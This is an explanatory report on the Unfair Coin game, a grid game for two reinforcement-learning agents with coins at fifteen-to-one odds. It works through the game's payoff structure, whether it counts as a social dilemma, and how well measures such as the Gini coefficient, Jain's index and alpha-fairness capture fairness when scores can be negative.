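# The Unfair Coin game: testing fairness between learning agents, and the limits of small games

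## What is the Unfair Coin game and where does it come from?

The Unfair Coin game is a simple computer game for two learning programs. A green player and a red player move around a grid and collect green and red coins. A player earns one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Green coins appear fifteen times as often as red ones. Kim and Sycara (2025) introduced the game in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* to test whether agents that learn by trial and error can cooperate and still divide the points fairly. The paper came out in August 2025 and appeared at that year's NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

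The rules of the Unfair Coin game, except for the odds on the coins, come from the Coin Game. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) used the Coin Game to study cooperation between self-interested agents.

### Learning agents and social dilemmas

In this field, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and picks an action. Its policy is the rule that maps each observation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. In the coin games, the policy is a neural network that takes the layout of the grid as input and outputs probabilities for the available moves. The game's designers assign a number, called a reward, to certain events, and the agent receives the reward when such an event occurs. An episode is one complete play of the game, and an agent's return is the total reward it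 collects over an episode.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that improve a policy through experience. The agent plays many episodes, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the network to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Nobody tells the agent which coins to take, and at first it moves more or less at random. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained their agents for 40,000 games.

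With two agents learning at once, the best policy for one depends on what the other has learned so far, and their interests may pull apart. The standard example of such a conflict is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Four letters name the payoffs:

- R, the reward, goes to each player if both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, goes to each if both defect.
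- T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to the one who cooperated in that case.

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. For example, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −1, a player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of −1 if the other defects. Defecting is better either way, but if both defect, each gets 1 when they could have had 3. For repeated play, theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S (here 6 > 4), so that players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

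Social dilemmas are a wider class of games in which each player is tempted to defect, although mutual cooperation is better for each than mutual defection. *SocialJax* (Guo, Willis and colleagues, 2025), a collection of such games for learning agents, uses a definition that separates two sources of the temptation. Mutual cooperation must be better than both mutual defection (R > P) and being exploited (R > S). The game must also have greed, fear or both. Greed means that exploiting a cooperator is better than cooperating with one (T > R), and fear means that defecting against a defector is better than being exploited by one (P > S). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear.

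### The Coin Game of 2017

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players choose explicitly between "cooperate" and "defect". Most real conflicts of interest don't offer such an explicit choice. Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted a game in which cooperation would depend on how a player behaves over hundreds of small steps.

The board is five squares by five. Two players, red and blue in the original, each move up, down, left or right at every step. If there is no coin on the board, one appears with probability 0.1 on a random square, and it is equally likely to be red or blue. A player takes a coin by moving onto it and receives +1, whatever its colour. If the coin was the other player's colour, the other player receives −2. During training, each game had a small chance of ending at every step, so games lasted 500 steps on average.

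Players cooperate through own-colour play, in which each collects only coins of its own colour. The obvious way to defect is indiscriminate play, in which a player collects every coin it can reach. A player who takes the other's coin gains one point, but the other player loses two, so two indiscriminate players mostly undo each other's gains.

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained agents under two reward schemes, with a hundred repetitions. Agents rewarded only for their own points learned to take coins of every colour, while agents rewarded for both players' points learned to take only their own colour. The researchers then paired the trained agents in games of fixed length. Two own-colour players earned an average of 68 points each, and two indiscriminate players earned 2 each. When an indiscriminate player faced an own-colour player, the indiscriminate player earned 109 and the own-colour player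 lost 56. These payoffs again form a Prisoner's Dilemma, with T = 109, R = 68, P = 2 and S = −56, but they are totals over a whole game rather than payoffs for single moves.

The purpose was to recreate tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. This is harder on a grid, where a step towards the other player's coin might be the start of a theft or only a detour. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore built an agent that simulated how much its partner stood to gain by straying from cooperative play and kept a running total. Once the total crossed a threshold, the agent switched to indiscriminate play for long enough to cancel the gain. Two such agents earned 63 points each, close to the score for full cooperation. Against an indiscriminate player, the agent lost 14 points, while an agent that always cooperated lost 56.

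The two researchers ended with a caution about their definition of "cooperation", which was whatever maximizes the players' joint payoff. They thought this was reasonable for symmetric situations like their own, but not always appropriate. In the Coin Game, there is little conflict between the highest total and a fair split. Both colours are equally common, so the policy that earns the most points overall also divides them evenly, apart from chance.

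### Fifteen green coins to one red

Kim and Sycara took away the symmetry. In their version a new coin is green with probability 15/16 and red with probability 1/16, where both figures had been 1/2. The rewards stay as they were:

| Event | Green player | Red player |
|---|---|---|
| Green player takes a green coin | +1 | 0 |
| Green player takes a red coin | +1 | −2 |
| Red player takes a red coin | 0 | +1 |
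| Red player takes a green coin | −2 | +1 |

A short stretch of play shows how the points move. Suppose a green coin appears and the green player collects it: green has 1 point, red has 0. The next coin is also green but lands beside the red player, who takes it. Red now has 1 and green has dropped to −1. Green collects a third green coin and is back at 0. Then a rare red coin appears, and the green player gets there first, which brings green up to 1 and red down to −1. Four coins have gone and the two players together have nothing to show for them. Had each kept to its own colour, green would have had 3 points and red 1. (A real run of four coins would usually contain no red one at all.)

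The players still earn the largest total when each takes only coins of its own colour. But the green player now gets about fifteen points for every one that the red player gets, through no effort or skill of its own. In the original game, leaving each other's coins alone produced both a high total and an even split, so an observer could not tell which of the two the agents' training had steered them towards. With the odds at fifteen to one, the two aims call for different behaviour. To even things out, Kim and Sycara write, "the green agent must occasionally yield coins to the red agent". This lowers the total, because each green coin the red player takes gives red one point and takes two from green. The game was meant to test whether a learning method can balance the two aims or whether agents settle at one extreme.

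Some earlier methods for getting agents to cooperate let them give each other part of their reward. In Cleanup, another standard test game, apples grow only if somebody cleans up waste, and often some agents clean while others eat the apples and send gifts back. The outcome may look fair if the gifts are counted, but Kim and Sycara object that the cleaners still never receive the reward the task itself offers. They therefore judge fairness by task reward alone, which in the Unfair Coin game means points from coins.

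The Unfair Coin game can reasonably be called "bargaining-like". In a bargaining problem, two parties can both gain by reaching an agreement, but they have to settle how to divide the gain. Here, restraint leaves more points to share than a free-for-all does, and different patterns of restraint divide those points differently. But the players can't make or reject offers, send messages, compensate each other or sign an agreement. The closest they come to communicating is that, in Kim and Sycara's training set-up, each agent has access to the other's rewards as well as its own. Otherwise they interact only through movement, which is ambiguous. When the red player steps onto a green coin, the rewards are +1 and −2 whether green stood aside on purpose or arrived too late, so the score doesn't distinguish a concession from a theft. Any "agreement" between the players is a pair of habits that neither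 proposed and that developed together over many episodes of training.

### Different programs under one name

Later researchers built their own versions of the Coin Game, keeping the rewards of +1 and −2 but changing the grid and the supply of coins. The version in *D3C* (2020), a paper on reducing the harm from selfish behaviour among learning agents, stays close to the original. Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) rewrote the game in *JaxMARL* to run fast on graphics processors. Guo and colleagues did the same in *SocialJax*, but took their rules from Melting Pot, a large set of multi-agent test games.

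| Version | Grid | How coins appear |
|---|---|---|
| Lerer and Peysakhovich | 5 × 5, all of it visible | At most one coin at a time; on an empty board, a 0.1 chance per step of a new one |
| *D3C* | 5 × 5, all of it visible | Coins of both colours appear at random, with probability 0.005 per step |
| Rutherford and colleagues | Edges wrap round | Each collected coin reappears elsewhere in the same colour |
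| Guo and colleagues | A room, seen through an 11 × 11 window | Each empty tile has a 0.0005 chance per step of growing a coin of each colour |

The versions also differ in smaller ways. In JaxMARL, two players who reach a coin together both collect it. An independent copy of the Melting Pot game, meltingpot-pz's *Coins*, has seven actions, including turning on the spot and doing nothing. It also signals to a player when the partner has just taken one of that player's coins. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents received only the positions of the players and the coin.

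Some of these differences matter a good deal when one colour is more common than the other. Under the 2017 rule, no new coin appears until the current one is taken, so a red player who leaves green coins alone has to wait for the green player to take them. The JaxMARL rule replaces each coin with one of the same colour, which keeps the mix on the grid constant and leaves no colour draw to bias, so it would have to be changed to produce the Unfair Coin game.

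Kim and Sycara built their game by modifying SocialJax. They state the rewards and the two colour probabilities but not the size of the grid, the number of coins on it or the rate at which coins return. Presumably they kept the SocialJax values, though the 0.0005 comes from an edition of Guo and colleagues' paper that is later than Kim and Sycara's work. If so, coins pile up. At the published rate, a tile that nobody visits has a 63 per cent chance of holding a coin after 1,000 steps, the length of play that Kim and Sycara collected from each copy of the game before an update. If only the colour probabilities changed, a room with, say, 100 open tiles would grow at most about 100 coins in that time, about 94 green and 6 red. A red player that took only red coins would have to walk around many green coins to reach very few red ones.

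The original dilemma seems to survive the move to SocialJax. Guo and colleagues report that agents in their ordinary Coins game earned a mean return of 39 when trained on their own reward and 164 when trained on a shared one. They class the game with the Prisoner's Dilemma, but after mixing trained cooperators with trained defectors, they also listed it among the games that show fear, which they described as games where an agent does better to cooperate if all the others do. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's matches, by contrast, an agent scored 109 points by exploiting a cooperator and 68 by cooperating with it. The older result fits the rules better, since a player with a cooperative partner loses nothing by picking up the partner's coins when they lie in its path. The results may differ because of how well Guo and colleagues' defectors had learned to collect coins.

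## What can each player gain or lose by taking the other's coins?

In the original Coin Game, each player has as much to gain from theft as the other, and as much to lose. The Unfair Coin game has fifteen green coins for every red one, so the red player has many coins to steal and few to protect, and the reverse is true for the green player. The payoffs below are this report's own calculations from the published rules. They assume that the players together collect every coin and that, when both go after the same coin, each is equally likely to reach it first.

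### The payoffs per coin

In a run of 160 coins, on average 150 are green and 10 are red. If each player takes only coins of its own colour, the green player scores 150 points and the red player 10. If both players take coins of either colour indiscriminately, each picks up 75 green coins and 5 red ones, worth 80 points. But the green player loses 150 points for the 75 green coins that red took, while the red player loses 10 for the 5 red coins that green took. Green ends on −70 and red on +70.

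Other patterns of play need a formula. Let *a* be the share of green coins that the red player takes, and *b* the share of red coins that the green player takes. When a green coin appears, the green player gets +1 with probability 1 − *a* and −2 with probability *a*, which averages 1 − 3*a*. When a red coin appears, it gets *b* on average. The same reasoning applies to the red player with the colours swapped. Weighting each colour by how often it appears gives the return per coin:

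Green player: (15/16)(1 − 3*a*) + *b*/16

Red player: (15/16)*a* + (1 − 3*b*)/16

The two returns sum to 1 − (15*a* + *b*)/8. This total is 1 per coin when each player takes only its own colour. When each takes half of all the coins, the total is 0 whatever the odds. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, point out that two greedy players can expect scores that sum to 0 in their version of the game, where both colours are equally common. Each player expects 0 in that version, whereas in the Unfair Coin game one player expects a gain and the other an equal loss.

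Setting *a* and *b* to either 0 or 1/2 gives the four payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma notation for each player (own calculation, with the points from 160 coins in brackets):

| Payoff | Green player | Red player |
|---|---|---|
| T: it takes any coin, its partner only its own colour | 0.969 (155) | 0.531 (85) |
| R: both take only their own colour | 0.938 (150) | 0.063 (10) |
| P: both take any coin | −0.438 (−70) | 0.438 (70) |
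| S: it takes only its own colour, its partner any coin | −0.469 (−75) | −0.031 (−5) |

The green player's payoffs have the order of a Prisoner's Dilemma, T > R > P > S. Green gains only a little by taking red coins as well as its own, scoring 155 points instead of 150. It loses far more if red takes green coins while green takes only its own, dropping from 150 points to −75.

For the red player the order is T > P > R > S, which game theorists call Deadlock. A player with these payoffs does better to defect whatever its partner does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it also does better when both defect than when both cooperate. If both cooperate, red gains 15 points because green stops taking red coins, but gives up 75 points' worth of green coins. In a game with 80 coins of each colour, each player would gain 120 points and give up 40.

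### Where the red player stops gaining from cooperation

A player who takes the other's coin gains 1 point, and the coin's owner loses 3, which is the point it would have earned plus the penalty of 2. So if each player takes the same share of the other's coins, red gains overall when there are more than three green coins for every red one. If *p* is the proportion of green coins, red gets 1 − *p* when both players take only their own colour and *p* − 1/2 when both take coins of either colour indiscriminately, and these are equal at *p* = 3/4.

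Fifteen to one is far beyond that point. A milder imbalance would have kept the dilemma for both players. With two green coins to one red, for example, red would earn 0.333 per coin from own-colour play and 0.167 from indiscriminate play, so red too would have a reason to want restraint. Green would still earn twice as much as red when both held back, so the question of fairness would remain.

Having a common colour is an advantage only as long as the other player leaves those coins alone. At Kim and Sycara's odds, two agents that each learn to maximize their own points should end up taking every coin, with the red player ahead. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal in *Fairness over Equality*, a study of social dilemmas between unequal players. In one of their versions of Coins, whenever a particular agent takes its partner's coin, only coins of that agent's own colour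 appear for the next 25 steps. When both agents learned selfishly, that agent earned less than its partner, because the partner spent those steps collecting its coins.

### Is it still a social dilemma?

In the usual informal description of a social dilemma, mutual cooperation is better for each player than mutual defection. The Unfair Coin game does not fit this description if cooperation means taking only coins of one's own colour. The formal definitions give different answers.

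Guo and colleagues state their conditions in terms of the average payoffs to cooperators and to defectors for a given number of cooperators. Averaged over the two players, the payoffs in the table are T = 0.75, R = 0.5, P = 0 and S = −0.25 (own calculation). These have the order of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the game meets the conditions. But the original game, with its even odds, has the same four averages, and a game in which every coin was green would have them too. In that game the red player would own nothing, and "mutual defection" would mean that it took half of the green player's coins. The averages show that theft lowers the pair's total score, but they would show the same if only one player stood to gain from stopping it.

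Demir and colleagues require every condition to hold for each player separately. They also include the rule that steady cooperation must beat taking turns at exploitation.

| Condition | Green player | Red player |
|---|---|---|
| R > P | Holds (0.938 against −0.438) | Fails (0.063 against 0.438) |
| R > S | Holds (0.938 against −0.469) | Holds (0.063 against −0.031) |
| 2R > T + S | Holds (1.875 against 0.5) | Fails (0.125 against 0.5) |
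| Greed (T > R) or fear (P > S) | Both hold | Both hold |

In this calculation, a theft is worth the same to the thief whatever its partner does, so T + S always equals R + P. The first and third conditions are therefore equivalent, and red fails both above the 3/4 threshold.

Unequal payoffs alone don't stop both players from facing a Prisoner's Dilemma. In another of Demir and colleagues' versions of Coins, one agent earns 1.5 points per coin and the other 0.5. The better-paid agent loses 3 points when its partner takes one of its coins, and the other agent loses 1. If the colours are equally common and the players equally quick, the better-paid agent's payoffs over 160 coins are 180, 120, 0 and −60, in the order T, R, P, S, and its partner's are 60, 40, 0 and −20 (own calculation). The stakes are three times as high for the better-paid agent. Selfish learners in that game took coins of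 both colours and reached an average return of zero, which by this calculation would mean about zero for each agent. In the Unfair Coin game, an average of zero could mean 70 points for one player and −70 for the other.

In an older definition, Lerer and Peysakhovich call a game a social dilemma if no pair of policies that maximizes the players' total payoff is an equilibrium, so at least one player could always gain by departing from it. The Unfair Coin game meets this definition because either player can gain by leaving own-colour play. Lerer and Peysakhovich add that such a dilemma is solvable only if some strategies leave both players worse off than cooperation does, because a player needs a threat to use against its partner, which for their tit-for-tat agent is indiscriminate play.

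Green's threat to retaliate is too weak to deter red from stealing. If red takes green coins and green responds by taking red ones, red's score over 160 coins falls from 85 to 70, which is still seven times what it would earn by cooperating. Even if green reached every red coin first while red still took half of the green ones, red would score 55. Red's threat to retaliate does deter green. Green would gain 5 points by stealing, but if red retaliated, green's score would fall from 155 to −70. Reciprocity, the classic remedy for a social dilemma, can therefore deter the player with the common colour but not the one with the rare colour.

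The definition that applies to each player separately is more informative here. The pair loses heavily from mutual theft, and the green player faces a dilemma, but the red player has no selfish reason to want own-colour play. If agents settle into it, a shared reward or some other feature of the training must have led the red player to give up points, so they have not solved a dilemma that both of them faced.

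### The price of handing over a coin

If the green player yields coins for the sake of fairness, as Kim and Sycara suggest, it loses 3 points for each coin and red gains 1. Two of those 3 points come from the penalty that makes theft harmful. Without the penalty, green would lose only the 1 point that red gains.

On a graph with the green player's return per coin on the horizontal axis and the red player's on the vertical axis, own-colour play is the point (0.938, 0.063). A straight line runs up and to the left from there, along which red gains 1 for every 3 that green loses. It passes through (0.281, 0.281), where the two returns are equal, and (0, 0.375), where green's return is zero. It ends at (−1.875, 1), where red takes every coin of either colour.

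Every point on this line is efficient, meaning that neither player can get more unless the other gets less. By the formulas, three times red's return plus green's return equals 1.125 − *b*/2. This sum is highest when green takes no red coins, whatever the value of *a*, so no other pattern of play can give both players more than a point on the line does.

A second, much shorter line drops steeply from own-colour play to (1, −0.125), where green takes every coin. Points on this line are also efficient, but each red coin that green takes gives green 1 and leaves red 3 worse off. The players' combined payoff is highest at own-colour play, where the two lines meet.

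The two players' returns are equal at a point well up the longer line. To reach it in the run of 160 coins, red would have to take 35 of the 150 green coins, and green would have to take no red ones. Green would keep 115 coins but lose 70 points in penalties, leaving it with 45 points. Red would also have 45, from 35 green coins and 10 red ones. Compared with each player taking only its own coins, green would lose 105 points and red would gain 35, so the total would fall from 160 to 90.

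Indiscriminate play lies a little below the line, at (−0.438, 0.438), so some outcomes are better for both players. If green leaves the red coins alone and red, in return, takes 68 green coins instead of 75, green ends on −54 rather than −70, and red on 78 rather than 70. Both would be better off with red taking any number of green coins from 61 to 73.

Whether the game counts as a dilemma depends on which behaviour is called cooperation, a choice that Demir and colleagues note researchers have to make. If cooperation meant the bargain just described, with 68 green coins for red, instead of own-colour play, all of their conditions would hold for both players (own calculation). But it would be an odd sort of cooperation, because red would take nearly half of green's coins and green would benefit because red would otherwise take more. A purely selfish red player would accept neither own-colour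 play nor an even split in place of indiscriminate play. Whether a fair agreement has to start from what selfish play would give each side is a separate question.

### When one player is faster or coins stay on the ground

Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. Lerer and Peysakhovich's match results from the original game offer a check on equal reach. When two own-colour players met, each earned 68 points, which implies about 136 coins in all. When an indiscriminate player met an own-colour player, they scored 109 and −56 respectively. Those scores fit almost the same number of coins if the indiscriminate player took about 61 per cent of its partner's coins rather than half (own calculation). The larger share may be a matter of skill, since Lerer and Peysakhovich remark that fully trained selfish agents grab coins very quickly.

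In the Unfair Coin game, a red player that took 61 per cent of the green coins from a restrained partner would earn about 102 points rather than 85, and green's score would fall to about −125. The order of the payoffs would stay the same. A quicker green player would make mutual theft less profitable for red, but green would have to be much quicker to make it worse for red than own-colour play. Red does better from mutual theft if its share of the green coins is more than a fifth of green's share of the red ones. If the two race for every coin, red needs to win just over one race in six.

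Guo and colleagues' results give some evidence for the other assumption, that the players collect every coin. In their ordinary Coins game, agents trained on a shared reward collected about 164 coins of their own colours, which matches their return of 164. Agents trained on their own rewards collected about 101 coins of their own colours and had a return of 39. Each coin taken by the wrong player lowers the total return by 1, so these agents must have taken about 62 of each other's coins, or 163 coins in all (own calculation). The two totals are nearly identical, which suggests that the supply of coins limited how many the agents collected, and that agents who ignored each other's colour left few coins uncollected.

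The selfish agents also took only about 38 per cent of each other's coins, while the table assumes half. At odds of fifteen to one, this lower rate would reduce red's return from mutual theft from 0.44 to about 0.35 per coin, still more than five times what red would get from own-colour play.

The effect of leaving a coin on the ground depends on the version of the game. The 2017 version and that of Kong and colleagues allow only one coin at a time, so both players stop earning if green leaves a red coin and red doesn't collect it. Demir and colleagues also allow one coin at a time but remove it after 50 steps, which limits the delay. In SocialJax, an untouched coin blocks only the tile it lies on, so green can pass it by while play continues.

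Under the SocialJax rule, green can narrow the gap without giving red anything by leaving green coins uncollected. Each green coin that neither player takes lowers green's score by 1 point and leaves red's unchanged. If green picked up only 10 of its 150 coins and red kept to its own 10, both would finish on 10 points. The scores would be as equal as in the outcome in which red takes 35 green coins, but each player would have 35 fewer points. Average points per collected coin would not show this loss. Each player would average 0.5, the same as in own-colour play with even odds, although 140 of the 160 coins were left on the ground.

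## How are fairness and collective value measured in the game?

In the original Coin Game, own-colour play scores highest on both total value and fairness. With fifteen green coins to every red one, which outcome is best depends on the measure. Kim and Sycara use three measures that combine the size of the returns with their distribution, and two that depend only on the distribution.

In the formulas below, *g* is the green player's return and *r* is the red player's. All figures for the Unfair Coin game are this report's own calculations unless a source is named, and they assume that the players together collect every coin.

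### Measures of the total

Kim and Sycara define the collective return as the average of the players' returns, (*g* + *r*)/2. The sum would rank outcomes in the same order. Either way, a point counts the same whoever receives it, so a score of 160 for green and 0 for red is as good as 80 each.

Researchers who study coin games, including Guo and colleagues, also count how many of the collected coins match the collector's colour. Dividing this count by the number of coins collected gives the share of own-colour coins, which is another measure of the pair's total return. Each matching coin adds 1 point to the total and each non-matching coin subtracts 1, so if the share is *s*, the total is 2*s* − 1 per coin. A share of 100 per cent gives the maximum of 1, and a share of 50 per cent gives 0. The share does not depend on which player took the other's coins.

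Calculating the share of own-colour coins for each player separately does not solve that problem, because the unequal odds distort the result. When both players take coins indiscriminately, green picks up 75 green coins and 5 red ones, so 94 per cent of its coins are its own colour. Red picks up the same mixture, so its share is 6 per cent. Green looks almost perfectly cooperative even though the two players behave identically. A player's share is meaningful only when compared with how common its colour is.

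### Alpha-fairness

The three combined measures come from one family, alpha-fairness. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, introduced it for computer networks, where many connections compete for limited capacity. A parameter, alpha (α), sets how much extra weight goes to those who have less. For two players, the formula is:

U = (*g*^(1−α) + *r*^(1−α)) / (1 − α), if α is not 1

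U = log *g* + log *r*, if α = 1

A higher U is better. For any α above 0, an extra point adds less to U the more points the player already has, and this effect grows stronger as α rises. Three values of α give familiar measures:

- At α = 0, U is the sum of the returns.
- At α = 1, U ranks outcomes in the same order as the product *g* × *r*, which economists call Nash welfare. The square root of the product is the geometric mean, which gives the same ranking on the same scale as the returns themselves.
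- As α goes to infinity, the ranking comes to depend on the lowest return.

Kim and Sycara report the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum of the two players' returns for each case. All three figures are equal if both players have the same return. The more unequal the returns, the larger the gap between the mean and the minimum, with the geometric mean in between. In the Unfair Coin game, Kim and Sycara pay particular attention to this gap and to the minimum.

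### The Gini coefficient and Jain's index

The other two measures ignore the size of the returns and compare only their proportions. The Gini coefficient adds up the differences between all pairs of returns and divides by the total. With two players it is:

Gini = |*g* − *r*| / (2(*g* + *r*))

If neither player's return is negative, the Gini coefficient equals one half minus the poorer player's share of the total. For instance, a Gini of 0.25 means the poorer player has a quarter of the points.

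Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, proposed an index for shared computer systems. For two players it is:

Jain = (*g* + *r*)² / (2(*g*² + *r*²))

They proved that Jain's index rises when a small amount of a resource moves from a user who has more to one who has less. In their setting, none of the resource is lost in the transfer. In the Unfair Coin game, green loses 3 points for each point that red gains, and the index does not measure that loss.

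The range of both measures depends on the number of players, although Kim and Sycara describe it as 0 to 1. If no return is negative, the Gini coefficient for *n* players can't exceed (*n* − 1)/*n* (*Gini index and angle measure as special cases of a wider family*, 2015), and Jain's index can't fall below 1/*n* (*The Optimization Trilemma*, 2026). For two players, both limits are 0.5. A Gini coefficient of 0.45 would be moderate in a large group, but in a two-player game it means that one player has 95 per cent of the points.

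This makes it hard to compare games of different sizes. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) trained seven agents in Cleanup to maximize their total reward and found a Gini near 0.8. The most unequal division among seven players has a Gini of 0.86. With two players and non-negative returns, no division could reach 0.8.

With only two players, the Gini coefficient and Jain's index also carry the same information, because Jain = 1/(1 + 4 × Gini²), so reporting both for a single outcome adds no evidence beyond reporting one.

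### Three efficient outcomes

The table applies the measures to three outcomes on the efficient line from own-colour play towards equality. Along this line, red takes some green coins and green takes no red ones. The first outcome is own-colour play, the second has the highest Nash welfare when each player's gains are counted from zero, and the third is the equal split. Returns are per coin, with the points from 160 coins in brackets.

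| | Own-colour play | Highest Nash welfare | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green coins taken by red, out of 150 | 0 | 20 | 35 |
| Green player's return | 0.9375 (150) | 0.5625 (90) | 0.28125 (45) |
| Red player's return | 0.0625 (10) | 0.1875 (30) | 0.28125 (45) |
| Sum | **1** (160) | 0.75 (120) | 0.5625 (90) |
| Mean | **0.5** | 0.375 | 0.281 |
| Geometric mean | 0.242 | **0.325** | 0.281 |
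| Lowest return | 0.063 | 0.188 | **0.281** |
| Gini coefficient (lower is more equal) | 0.4375 | 0.25 | **0** |
| Jain's index (higher is more equal) | 0.566 | 0.8 | **1** |
| Share of own-colour coins | **100%** | 87.5% | 78.1% |

Each of the three outcomes is the best by at least one measure. Moving from own-colour play to the equal split reduces the total by 44 per cent. Moving only as far as the Nash optimum reduces it by 25 per cent and triples red's return.

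The Nash optimum is also the point of "proportional fairness", which Xu and colleagues use as a training goal. At this point, moving to any other outcome would bring total percentage gains no larger than the total percentage losses. For example, if red takes one more green coin, green loses 3 points and red gains 1. Starting from own-colour play, green loses 2 per cent of its score and red gains 10 per cent, so proportional fairness favours the change. When green has 90 points and red has 30, the loss and the gain are both 3.3 per cent. Beyond that point, green's percentage loss is larger than red's percentage gain.

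### How much inequality does each alpha accept?

The same reasoning works for other values of α. According to *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020), one more unit for the poorer party makes up for a loss of (richer return/poorer return)^α units to the richer party. In the Unfair Coin game, green loses 3 points for each point red gains. Red should therefore keep taking green coins until (*g*/*r*)^α falls to 3, which happens when green's return is 3^(1/α) times red's.

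Under own-colour play, green's return is 15 times red's. The formula gives this ratio when α is log 3/log 15, or about 0.41. For any smaller α, own-colour play is the best outcome, because red would gain too little from a change to justify green's loss.

| α | Green's return divided by red's | Points from 160 coins (green, red) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.41 | 15 | 150, 10 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 135, 15 | 150 |
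| 1 | 3 | 90, 30 | 120 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 66, 38 | 104 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 53, 42 | 95 |
| Infinity | 1 | 45, 45 | 90 |

A modest concern for equality, such as α = 0.3, doesn't change the recommended behaviour, while raising α from 0.41 to 1 reduces green's advantage from 15:1 to 3:1. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) repeats the usual criticism of alpha-fairness, that people often can't tell in advance which α suits their application. This matters a great deal here because the right number of green coins for red to take can be anything from 0 to 35, depending on α.

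Bargaining theory offers an argument for α = 1. John Nash showed in 1950 that a few conditions on a reasonable agreement between two parties lead to the outcome with the highest product of gains. But *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* warns that the proof depends on the strong assumption that the sizes of the two parties' gains can't be compared. Most people who find scores of 150 and 10 unfair are making that comparison. The product also depends on the baseline from which each player's gains are counted. Zero is a natural baseline for a score, but it isn't what the players would get if they failed to cooperate.

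### When scores fall below zero

Jain, Chiu and Hawe required all amounts to be non-negative, and a network connection can't receive negative capacity. They noted that an extension to negative amounts was still under investigation. Scores in the Unfair Coin game can be negative. For example, indiscriminate play can leave green with −70 and red with 70.

When the scores are −70 and 70, the Gini coefficient is undefined because it divides by the total, which is zero. Near this point, its values are absurd. If red takes one fewer green coin, the scores are −67 and 69 and the Gini is 34. If red takes one more, they are −73 and 71 and the Gini is −36, which would rank as far fairer than perfect equality. *Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure* (2021) describes both problems in general terms and notes that an adjusted definition can handle negative values. Kim and Sycara use an unadjusted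 version, and their figure of 0.509 for agents trained on their own rewards is possible only if some of the returns were negative. Jain's index remains defined, but it can drop below 0.5 and is 0 for scores of −70 and 70.

Alpha-fairness has a similar problem. *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) restricts it to returns that are not negative, and for α of 1 or more, returns must be above zero. At α = 1, U is undefined if green's return is negative, because a negative number has no real logarithm. At α = 2, the formula becomes −1/*g* − 1/*r*, which gives a misleading result. It is 0 for scores of −70 and 70 and about −0.04 for scores of 45 and 45, so indiscriminate play would rate higher than the equal split.

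One remedy is to add the same amount to every score so that none is negative. Xu and colleagues do this in their analysis of simple games by subtracting the lowest payoff that any player can get. In the Unfair Coin game, the lowest score from 160 coins is −300, which green gets if red takes all the green coins and green takes no red ones. Adding 300 to both scores turns own-colour play into 450 and 310, and the equal split into 345 and 345. Own-colour play now has the highest product, so a measure chosen for its concern with fairness favours the same behaviour as the plain sum. Adding as little as 60 points to each score produces this result. The shift narrows the relative gap between red's 10 points and green's 150, so the product gives less weight to red's need for more.

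The mean and the minimum work for any numbers without adjustment. This makes the minimum the safest measure for this game among those that take account of distribution.

### Equal but poor

The Gini coefficient and Jain's index don't reflect how many points the players earn in total. If green leaves so many coins on the ground that both players finish on 10 points, the Gini coefficient is 0 and Jain's index is 1, the same as when both finish on 45. In the original Coin Game, Lerer and Peysakhovich's indiscriminate pairs, with 2 points each, are no less equal by either measure than their own-colour pairs, with 68 each.

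*Beyond Scalar Welfare* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which four agents share one server. Agents that moved at random used the server 16 per cent of the time and shared it fairly evenly, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.26. Agents that learned independently used it 99 per cent of the time, but their coefficient was 1.56 and the worst-off agent got almost nothing. Someone who looked only at this coefficient would choose the random agents.

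Alpha-fairness avoids this mistake as long as α is finite and the returns are positive, because U then rises whenever either player gains. The outcome that maximises U is always efficient, as *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* notes. The minimum is less reliable because it gives the same score to 10 points each as to own-colour play, where red gets 10 points and green gets 150. It does rank 45 points each above both of these outcomes.

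### Inequality without exploitation

In a symmetric game, a gap between two players' scores shows that one has taken advantage of the other. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, showed this for language models playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. They ran 12,000 ten-round games, each between two copies of the same model. Both copies received the same payoff whenever they made the same choice, so a gap could open only in rounds where one cooperated and the other defected.

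The gap in average scores is therefore the difference between how often the first player exploits the second and how often the second exploits the first. A single exploitative round produces a gap of 1, so if one player exploits the other in three rounds out of ten and is exploited in one, the average gap is 0.2. This equation held in all 12,000 games. The gap was zero in 31.9 per cent of them, and across all games its correlation with the total amount of one-sided exploitation was 0.90. The correlation falls short of 1 because exploitation in one direction cancels exploitation in the other. Equality was high both when the players mostly defected and when they mostly cooperated, and lower in between. Han and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't read a small gap between such players as a preference for equal outcomes.

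The Coin Game with even odds works the same way. If *a* is again red's share of the green coins and *b* is green's share of the red ones, the gap *g* − *r* is 2(*b* − *a*) per coin. The gap is zero when neither player takes the other's coins, or when both take the same share.

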